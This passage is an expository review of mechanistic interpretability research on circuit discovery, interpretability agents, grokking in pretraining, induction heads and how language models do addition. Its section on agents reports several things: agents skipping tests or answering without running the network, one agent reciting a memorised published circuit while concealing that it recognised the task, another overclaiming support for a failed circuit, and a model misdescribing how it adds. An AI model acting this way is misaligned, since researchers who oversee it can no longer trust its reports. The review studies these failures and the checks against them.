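| Lieberum and colleagues, Chinchilla | 45 parts, patched together | Most of the accuracy | A sample from six exam topics |
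| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | Features in one example attribution graph | 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt | One prompt |

Removal tests show a clearer difference. The addition network did worse than random guessing without ten of its 512 directions, so nothing else in it could do the addition. GPT-2 small performed almost as well after losing its three main name-copying heads.

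Explanations of a narrow task in a larger model can still score very well. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found did, although the researchers didn't have a formula for each neuron. Papers also define "completeness" differently. Arora and colleagues test only whether the behavior disappears when they ablate the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues use the word for the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features rather than error nodes, and one of their example graphs for the 18-layer model scored 0.80.

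### Handing the work to AI agents

Since 2023, programs have been able to find circuits, first by patching and pruning and then with gradients. They return a list of parts and connections, but someone still has to work out what each part does. The first attempts to automate this step gave a language model the text that activates a neuron and asked it to describe the neuron. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates a different step, grouping the features in an attribution graph. More recent systems are agents that run experiments. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it and revises it.

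Such agents are hard to grade because nobody knows the true explanation of most circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, therefore used 84 small transformers that other researchers had each trained to contain a known circuit. Their agent examines one part at a time, forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it by intervention, and tries again if the test fails.

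| Model running the agent | Right type of role for a part | Right description of the whole task | Code that ran without errors | Correct descriptions in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |

The last column shows results for a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at describing tasks in the artificial networks but by far the worst on this circuit. It often treated signals that were only correlated with the answer as causes of it. An agent's score on artificial circuits may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will do on a real model.

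The agents' hypotheses usually followed from what they had observed. Mistakes were more common in the testing stage, where agents planned experiments that didn't test the whole claim or wrote code that failed. The much stronger models released since then probably make fewer coding errors, but choosing a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong is a different skill, and agents may skip the test if nobody requires one. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

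### Catching the agents' mistakes

Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one can be misleading, because the underlying model may have memorized the published one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits from earlier papers, and its explanations looked competitive with the human ones. But when they asked the model about the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It had never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis.

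They tested how far the agent relied on memory by scrambling its experimental results. Its accuracy hardly changed under moderate scrambling but fell sharply when the results were mostly noise, so it was relying at least partly on the evidence. But running its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage. A simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one step did about as well.

The published explanations weren't always right either. One paper described an attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

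They therefore proposed a check that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Researchers can use this to test whether an agent has grouped heads sensibly. On average, the agent's groups were better than random ones but worse than those in the published papers. The check doesn't show whether the agent's description of a group is correct, so it replaces only part of a human review.

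Another safeguard is a second agent that reads the first one's code and data as well as its report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built one in *The Story is Not the Science* and used it to find serious errors. In one case, a research agent had claimed strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. In another, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts. A human reviewer could have caught both errors by comparing the conclusion with the numbers, but an agent can do this for thousands of reports.

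With these checks, agents can already do much of the repetitive work of running experiments and writing descriptions. But in the studies by Khan and Haklay and their colleagues, the agents started from a circuit that someone else had already found, for a behavior that a person had chosen. For a commercial model, someone still has to decide which of its many behaviors to examine and find prompts that produce them.

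## Following a large model through training, and whether it groks

The researchers who explained the addition network could divide its training into three phases because they had checkpoints from the whole run and could score each one on pairs the network had never seen. Some open language models now come with checkpoints too, but scoring those checkpoints is harder because it isn't clear what the unseen examples should be.

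### Why the usual definition doesn't fit

Grokking experiments compare a network's performance on examples it has trained on many times with its performance on examples it has never trained on. A language model in pre-training trains on most of its text only about once, so its loss on each new batch usually measures how well it predicts unseen text. The training and test curves are therefore nearly the same, and no long gap can open between them.

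There is also no test set that matches the training data. Developers judge language models by exams and programming problems, which are quite different from web pages. A model that has only been pre-trained may fail an exam just because it doesn't follow the instructions.

Anyone who looks for grokking in pre-training therefore has to decide what counts as a training example, when the model has fitted it, and what to test. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses "grokking" more loosely, for models with 4 and 14 billion parameters that made little progress during reinforcement learning for a long time, then quickly learned to solve their training problems. Training success rose suddenly, with no delay between training and test performance.

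### Local delays in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 training texts from each of four domains (math, code, commonsense and organic chemistry) and measured the model's loss on each text at every checkpoint. A text counts as memorized from a given checkpoint if, there and at every later one,

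loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ.

They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain, so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the final checkpoint.

This is a weak kind of memorization. In a robustness check on the chemistry texts, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%, whereas a grokking network fits its training examples almost perfectly. Li and colleagues also point out that the loss on a text may settle before the model has trained on it. In a grokking experiment, that would count as generalization.

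To measure test performance, they briefly instruction-tuned each checkpoint with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and then ran standard benchmarks. They discarded the 10% of test items that the model was most likely to have seen already. They counted an item as learned from the checkpoint after which the model answered it correctly with at most one mistake.

The researchers then had to decide which test items belonged with which training texts. They grouped the texts by when the model memorized them and the test items by when it learned them. A separate model turned every text and item into a vector, and the researchers averaged the similarities between each training group and each test group. An assignment algorithm then matched the groups one to one to maximize total similarity.

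The researchers found no delay across the whole model. But in the four pairs of math groups they plotted, test accuracy rose only after the training loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorized later. Accuracy on math and code also started to improve only after the model had memorized many more texts than it needed for commonsense and chemistry. The researchers call this "local grokking".

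The sharp rise in these plots comes partly from how the test items were grouped. All the items in a group became reliably correct at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump there. The remaining evidence is the order of events and the length of the gaps. Both depend on matching training texts to test items by similarity, and a training text can resemble a test item without having taught the model to answer it. The checkpoints are also about 500 billion tokens apart, so even a gap of one checkpoint covers more text than a Pythia model's entire training.

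### Expert pathways

Li and colleagues also looked for something inside the model that kept changing after the loss settled. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 experts and sends each token to eight of them. For each text, they listed the experts that carried most of the routing weight in each layer, and called the full list the text's pathway. They compared two pathways by counting how many experts they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

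Early in training, nearly all texts took the same route through the model's experts. The routes then spread apart, and after memorization the routes of texts from the same domain became more alike again. This convergence was strongest in the early layers, while routes in the last layer became less alike. The similarity between math and code routes showed no steady trend, so the model wasn't simply sending everything to the same experts.

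Pathway distance followed benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains. The loss on held-out text tracked accuracy much less closely, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.55. If the result holds up, developers could monitor progress without running benchmarks. But the researchers used only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its steady rise, leaving fewer than ten points per domain, all from one training run. Any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly.

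### Grammar the model had and hadn't seen

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that each checkpoint in this study got extra training before the test, so it is unclear whether the delays come from pre-training alone. They also object that the study defined grokking by the training loss, without a held-out set that matched the training examples. Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with twice as many LoRA dimensions and got nearly the same correlations, but every version still had the extra training, so this doesn't answer the first objection.

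Muckatira and colleagues chose BLiMP, a task that needs no instructions. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

To imitate a training set and a test set, they took the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and searched for it in the model's training text. A pair counted as exposed if either version occurred word for word, and as unexposed otherwise.

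They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices in a run. The lag is the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones.

| Point of grammar | Lag in steps, three runs | Runs with a significant lag |
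|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300, 900, never reached 80% | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" with raising verbs | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

To check whether the lag could be due to chance, the researchers split the same pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the two group sizes the same, and measured the lag each time. In most runs that showed a lag, hardly any random split produced one as long, so the lag probably wasn't an accident of how the pairs were divided.

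Six of BLiMP's 67 sets met the conditions for the test. Most of the other 61 were too easy or too hard for models of this size. Five of the six showed a significant lag, and the main analysis included only those five, so "five out of six" is the fairer summary.

Random splits rule out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. A phrase that occurs in 200 million tokens tends to consist of common words, and a model probably learns the grammar of common words first, whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. A random split mixes common and rare words evenly, so it can't detect an effect of word frequency. The exposed group also includes phrases that appeared only near the end of the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model was already getting them right.

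The effect is also much milder than classical grokking. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so the models were still learning from their training text throughout. The lags of 100 to 900 steps correspond to roughly 10 to 90 million tokens. Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue of grokking and note that an unexposed pair may still follow a rule that appears in many other sentences the model was trained on.

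They also found that the smallest model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs sooner than the largest on most sets. They suggest that a small model has to learn general patterns earlier because it has less capacity. But the largest model trained at half the learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.

Even a clear delay doesn't show what caused it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model mathematically and shows that similar learning curves can have different causes. In some cases the model has almost fully learned the useful feature, but leftover weights on irrelevant inputs keep its test accuracy low. So although both studies found delays, neither has shown that a language model goes through the same process as the addition network.

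### When memorizing is faster

One can ask which conditions produce grokking in small networks and whether pre-training meets them, rather than search for grokking in a language model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime p.

They began by measuring how much a network can memorize. They trained networks on random answers, which contain no rule to discover, and found that capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorizing the training half of the division table takes

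K = ½ × p(p − 1) × log₂(p + 2) bits,

because there are p(p − 1) possible questions and the network chooses among p + 2 symbols. For p = 113, this gives

½ × 113 × 112 × log₂(115) = 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits.

Dividing by 0.785 gives about 55,000 parameters.

It would be natural to expect grokking to start at this size, since a network can't memorize the table first if the table doesn't fit. But networks well above it still generalized without delay. What mattered was speed. Song and Ye measured how many epochs a network needs to memorize the same amount of random data, and how many it needs to generalize on the real task. They fitted a formula to each:

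epochs to memorize ≈ 2.94 × exp(15.5 × K / (0.785 × P))

epochs to generalize ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

where P is the number of parameters. For p = 113, the formulas give:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 50 | 80 |

A larger network both memorizes and generalizes faster, but memorization speeds up more. Between 200,000 and 300,000 parameters, memorizing becomes faster than generalizing, so above roughly that size the network should fit its training examples first and generalize later. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. Grokking typically began at about 32% fewer parameters than the crossing predicted.

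Their definition of grokking is generous. A network size counts if all ten runs show any delay between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, and near the threshold the shortest delay was often only a few epochs. The measured times also depend on how the network is scored. Song and Ye recorded training accuracy with dropout on, which switches off random parts of the network. With dropout off during scoring, memorization looked 2 to 14 times faster, which would move the crossing.

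### A prime beyond which nothing groks

As p increases, the table gets longer and a network needs more parameters to memorize it quickly. A network with more parameters also generalizes faster, so it becomes harder for a network to memorize the table before it generalizes. According to the formulas, the two curves only just touch at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), and above that value no network of any size should grok consistently.

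Song and Ye fitted the formulas to primes up to 139 and then checked larger ones. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. At 199, there was no delay in 157 of the 190 runs, a delay in 30, and an unclear result in three. The boundary isn't exact, though, because five network sizes at 173, 181 and 191 still grokked in every run.

If too much data prevents grokking, less data should bring it back, and they tested this too. At p = 197, networks trained on 40% of the table instead of 50% began to grok at about 760,000 parameters, and those trained on 25% began at about 107,000.

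When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at 197, the curves crossed, although the formulas predicted they wouldn't. The formulas were therefore better at predicting the general trend than at explaining it.

### What this suggests about huge corpora

By the same arithmetic, pre-training is far from these conditions. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens were random, each would take about 17 bits to store, or 5.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 1.3 × 10¹² bits, less than 1/400 of that. Real text is far more predictable, but even at 2 bits per token, the corpus would take about 50 times as many bits as the model could hold.

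A model in this position can't memorize its whole corpus before it starts to generalize, so a single delay across everything it learns seems unlikely. The experiments with large primes support this, since more data favored immediate generalization even in networks with ample capacity to store the table.

This is far from a proof, because the constants come from small transformers doing modular division, and Song and Ye found that they need recalibrating for each training set-up. Their tests with deeper networks were inconclusive. Nobody has defined how long a model takes to "generalize" on ordinary text, and Song and Ye describe doing so as a major future project.

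A training corpus also covers many tasks. The model may well have far more capacity than it needs to memorize a passage that occurs thousands of times, or a small dataset that developers use repeatedly in later training. Local delays like those Li and colleagues describe are therefore compatible with Song and Ye's results. The best place to start looking for grokking in a commercial model is the data repeated most often in training.

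### Sudden changes inside language models

Language models can change abruptly during training whether or not they grok. The standard example is the appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Zelda Quint" appears in a text and "Zelda" appears again later, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Zelda" and makes "Quint" more likely to come next. This normally takes at least two layers, because an earlier head first has to record, at each position, which token came before it.

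In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that these heads form quite suddenly early in training, with a visible bump in the loss curve. At about the same time, the models became much better at using information from earlier in a text. The finding made induction heads the usual test case for sudden changes in language models.

Later work has explained part of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per training step) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads form after about

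574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens.

For the settings they tested, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, although they trained only models of up to 350 million parameters themselves and used published Pythia checkpoints for the rest. The heads never formed when the context had 16 tokens or fewer.

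The sudden appearance also seems to have a gradual cause, as it did in the addition network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the run, not clustered around the moment the heads appeared. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that period.

The heads that perform induction can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested every attention head at ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In all three models, induction heads were present early, after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo. But when the first set of induction heads was compared with the final set, only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the behavior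 almost completely, while other heads developed it later. An explanation of one of those early heads would no longer be accurate for the finished model, where the head does something else.

Xu also shows how sparse checkpoints can make a change look more sudden than it was. Many heads in language models eventually put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In OLMo, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between two of the checkpoints Xu examined. The model trained on about 147 billion tokens in between, and the rise could have taken anywhere from a small part of that training to all of it.

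### One run or many

Xu studied one training run per model, so we can't know whether OLMo would show the same jump if Ai2 trained it again. Repeated runs of smaller models suggest that only some features of the run would recur.

The location of an attention head depends largely on chance, so researchers who find a head in one training run can't expect to find it in the same place in another. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained the same model with three random seeds. Induction heads appeared in every run, in 12 different places, but none of those places was common to all three. When the runs started from weights already trained on English, they had three of four places in common.

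Benchmark results can also vary between runs, more on some benchmarks than on others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks differed greatly between runs, even when only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a change in training with three seeds. The average benchmark gain was between 1.7 and 1.9 points in all three runs, but the effect on BLiMP, the grammar test that Muckatira and colleagues used, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so with a single run the researchers could have concluded either that the change helps grammar or that it hurts.

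Other studies found more agreement across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and concluded that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds and found a very similar overall organization, with the largest differences later in training.

Chance can also make a gradual change look like a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that on some artificial tasks, runs with different seeds either succeed or fail, with little in between. As models get larger, the share of successful runs may rise gradually. If that share is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 70% for a large one, a researcher who trains one model of each size will see only the large model succeed about a quarter of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25), and only the small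 model fail equally often. In about half of such experiments, the ability would therefore seem to appear suddenly at a particular size.

In Song and Ye's data, six of ten runs of one network at the prime p = 149 grokked and four generalized immediately, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Across their grid of 1,736 combinations of network size and prime, using five seeds instead of ten changed the conclusion for 76.

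Even a result that repeats in a few training runs may not be typical. If something happens in three runs out of three, its true frequency could, at the usual 95% confidence level, still be as low as 37%. Ten out of ten raises that lower limit to 74%. A commercial model is normally trained only once, and repeating the run would cost as much as the original.

Early events are an exception, because researchers only have to repeat the beginning of training. OLMoE trains on about 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts induction heads after about 1.1 billion tokens, or 250 steps, though this is slightly outside the range they tested. The first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, far too late to check the prediction. But the first 20 billion tokens are only 0.4% of the full run, and the code and data are public, so a well-equipped university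 group could retrain that part several times with different seeds and save a checkpoint every few steps. An ability that appears halfway through training would take more than a hundred times as much computing power to study in the same way.

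## Checking whether a small-network finding holds in a large model

Repeating even part of a large model's training is expensive, so researchers often work out an idea on small networks and hope it also holds in large ones. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of finding.

### Mechanisms, numbers and methods

A mechanism is a way of computing something, such as adding two numbers by rotating around a circle. One found in a small network may reappear in a large model that has to solve the same problem from similar inputs. But a problem often has several solutions, as the clock and pizza networks show, so a large model that can add may do it another way.

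Numbers are less likely to carry over. The addition network took about 10,000 epochs to generalize and used five frequencies, but those figures depended on its data, weight decay and random starting values, all of which differ in a commercial model. A formula based on models of many sizes, like the one for when induction heads form, is a better guide than a single figure, though it can still fail for models much larger than those it was based on.

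A method such as the Fourier transform or ablation can work in a large model, even if it gives a different answer than in the small network, as long as its assumptions hold. For example, removing waves requires a complete table of inputs. A researcher can also make such a table for a narrow task in a language model, such as the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

### The procedure

1. State the finding precisely enough that a measurement could contradict it. "Networks add by rotation" is too vague. "The activations for numbers lie on circles, and moving one around its circle changes the answer by the matching amount" can turn out to be false.
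2. Decide whether it is a mechanism, a number or a method. A mechanism should have the same steps in the large model, though not in the same heads or neurons. A number should have the same value, within a margin chosen beforehand. A method should be as reliable as it was on the small network.
3. Write down what the large model should show before looking, along with what a rival explanation predicts. Allow for known differences between the networks, such as how they split numbers into tokens.
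4. Test the prediction at several sizes, preferably in a family of models trained on the same data, and then in a second family. A match in one model may be luck, while a series of sizes shows whether the match gets better or worse.
5. Intervene in the large model. Replace its activations with the ones the finding implies, and check that the output changes as predicted. Repeat this with a control that should fail, such as a formula fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order.

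The last step is especially important in a large model, which represents so many things that almost any pattern may be present somewhere without affecting the answer.

### What to expect for ordinary addition

Addition is the best case to examine because several teams have looked for the small network's method in language models. The task is slightly different, since the small network adds modulo 113 and should answer 60 + 70 with 17, while a language model should answer 130.

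The last digit of a sum does wrap around, however. It depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being added, so finding it is addition modulo 10. If language models use circles, the circles would probably fit the decimal system, for example by making a full turn every 10 numbers. The models would also need some measure of size, because 5 and 15 fall at the same point on a circle with a period of 10.

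*Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes another small network, a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. The network processes the digits in separate, parallel streams and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. It may be a better guide than the modular addition network to a model like Gemma 2 9B, which reads each digit as a separate token. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for each number up to 999, so it is closer to the modular addition network in this respect.

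### Waves in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

They then measured how each layer changed the logits of the possible answers. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to the right answer, 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by a number such as 2, which gives all the even numbers. A Fourier transform of these logits showed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

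Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model used the waves by filtering them out of different parts of the network. Slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, represent the rough size of the answer, and fast waves represent its remainders.

| Accuracy after removing | From attention | From the feed-forward parts | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

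The mistakes also fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the feed-forward parts, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6.

The team trained a network the size of GPT-2 XL from scratch on the sums alone. It reached 94.4% accuracy, was often off by one, and showed no fast waves. GPT-2 XL had learned them from ordinary text, before it saw the addition exercises. A smaller GPT-2 trained only on sums reached 54%, but it reached 100% when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed. A network trained only on the narrow task can therefore mislead even if it is as large as the model it stands in for, so researchers checking whether a finding transfers should vary the training data as well as the size.

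### From circles to a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same structure in three models not fine-tuned for addition. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia 6.9B answered 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes each number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the numbers would lie on a helix, the shape of a spring, going around a circle while moving along a line.

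To test the description, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the correct number's activation, or with an approximation of it. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's logit, best layer |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
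| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and removing the helix from the activation hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

The circles also predict which mistakes a model should make. For 36 + 59, suppose that each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from 95, as in the addition network, and that all four circles count equally. Then 95 scores 4. Its neighbors 94 and 96 score only about 1.1, mainly because they are odd or even in the wrong way, but 85 and 105 score about 3.8. Errors should therefore usually be multiples of 10. (The circles give 195 the same score as 95, so the line has to rule it out.)

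Zhou and colleagues found that when language models added numbers incorrectly, most of their answers were off by a multiple of 10. When the models were given four worked examples, this was true of 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of those of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Without worked examples, the figure was 100% for the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 87% for PaLM-2. This is weak evidence about how closed models add, because a person who forgets to carry a 1 is also off by a multiple of 10.

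### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the helices through GPT-J's layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts when all the others were held at their average values. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of that performance, a much looser fit than in the addition network.

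The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm, but their evidence doesn't fully support the name. They couldn't find out how the model combines waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b, though they suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the addition network. That step is the core of the clock explanation and distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

The helix also described the sum less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. In GPT-J, it did worse than the nine general directions on three tasks (whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation), so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that matters for other tasks.

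### A collection of rules of thumb

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B too, along with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm.

In Llama 3 8B, researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Other rules depend on different properties, such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them make 158 more likely.

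A program matched 91% of the important neurons in the middle and late layers to at least one type of rule. The researchers then switched off all the neurons matched to one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on sums to which the rule applied, and usually by less on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

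They also followed Pythia 6.9B through training. The rules were already the main mechanism at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint they examined that could do arithmetic well. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. In the addition network, rotation had replaced memorized answers during training. They saw no sign of a similar replacement in Pythia, although one could have happened before step 23,000.

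The researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, which makes a high matching rate easier to achieve. The ablations are better evidence. They show that the neurons matter for certain sums, but they don't rule out a more general algorithm in the model.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also applied attribution graphs to addition. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths that together gave the answer, 95. One path combined the numbers' rough sizes and led to features for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for a sum ending in 5.

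Anthropic's researchers describe the digit features as a lookup table, like the one-digit sums that children memorize. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the usual school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the graph.

The lookup features were also active outside written sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A network trained only on addition couldn't have revealed this, because it never has to recognize that a citation requires addition.

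### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same behavior. A neuron that is active for even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that is active for results between 150 and 180 helps represent the rough size of the answer. The split between size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku closely resembles the split between slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves matter but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

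One of the two remaining disagreements is whether the model forms a single representation of the sum that later layers use. A collection of separate rules wouldn't need one. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the last token's activations with the nine-part helix for a + b, and at some layers this worked better than using 27 general directions. This is fairly strong evidence for a shared representation, at least in that model.

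It is also unsettled whether the model gets the last digit by multiplying waves or by looking up memorized pairs of digits. There are only 100 pairs, so a lookup table would take up little of the model's capacity. But the transcoder behind Anthropic's graphs represents each input with a few active features, so it might have split a smooth rotation into what look like separate table entries. A good test would compare both explanations on the same model, using its original neurons and all 10,000 sums.

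| Explanation of the modular addition network | What happens to it in language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers lie on circles | Holds, but the models also represent size |
| The frequencies vary from run to run | Seems not to hold: periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur in different models |
| Waves in a + b form before the answer | Holds in three models, least clearly in Llama 3.1 8B |
| The network multiplies waves to get a + b | Not shown |
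| One short formula explains nearly all the output | Not shown |
| Rotation replaces memorized answers during training | No sign of it in Pythia 6.9B after step 23,000 |

The method, the Fourier transform, carried over best from small networks to large models. The mechanism carried over in part, and the particular frequencies didn't. Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of other sizes may have learned different algorithms.

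### The same circuit at several sizes

The models compared on addition differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a difference between them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) kept the training data and architecture the same by using the Pythia family in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Their four tasks included the one about Mary and John from the GPT-2 small study.

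For that task, they worked out the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model and then measured how much each of its main steps mattered in the larger ones. The steps were broadly the same and stayed important throughout the rest of training. However, the smallest of these models didn't use heads that detect a repeated name directly, while the others did. Heads that reduce the scores of repeated words helped in Pythia, although similar heads had hurt performance in GPT-2 small.

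The parts that carried out the steps were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads kept the circuit working. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

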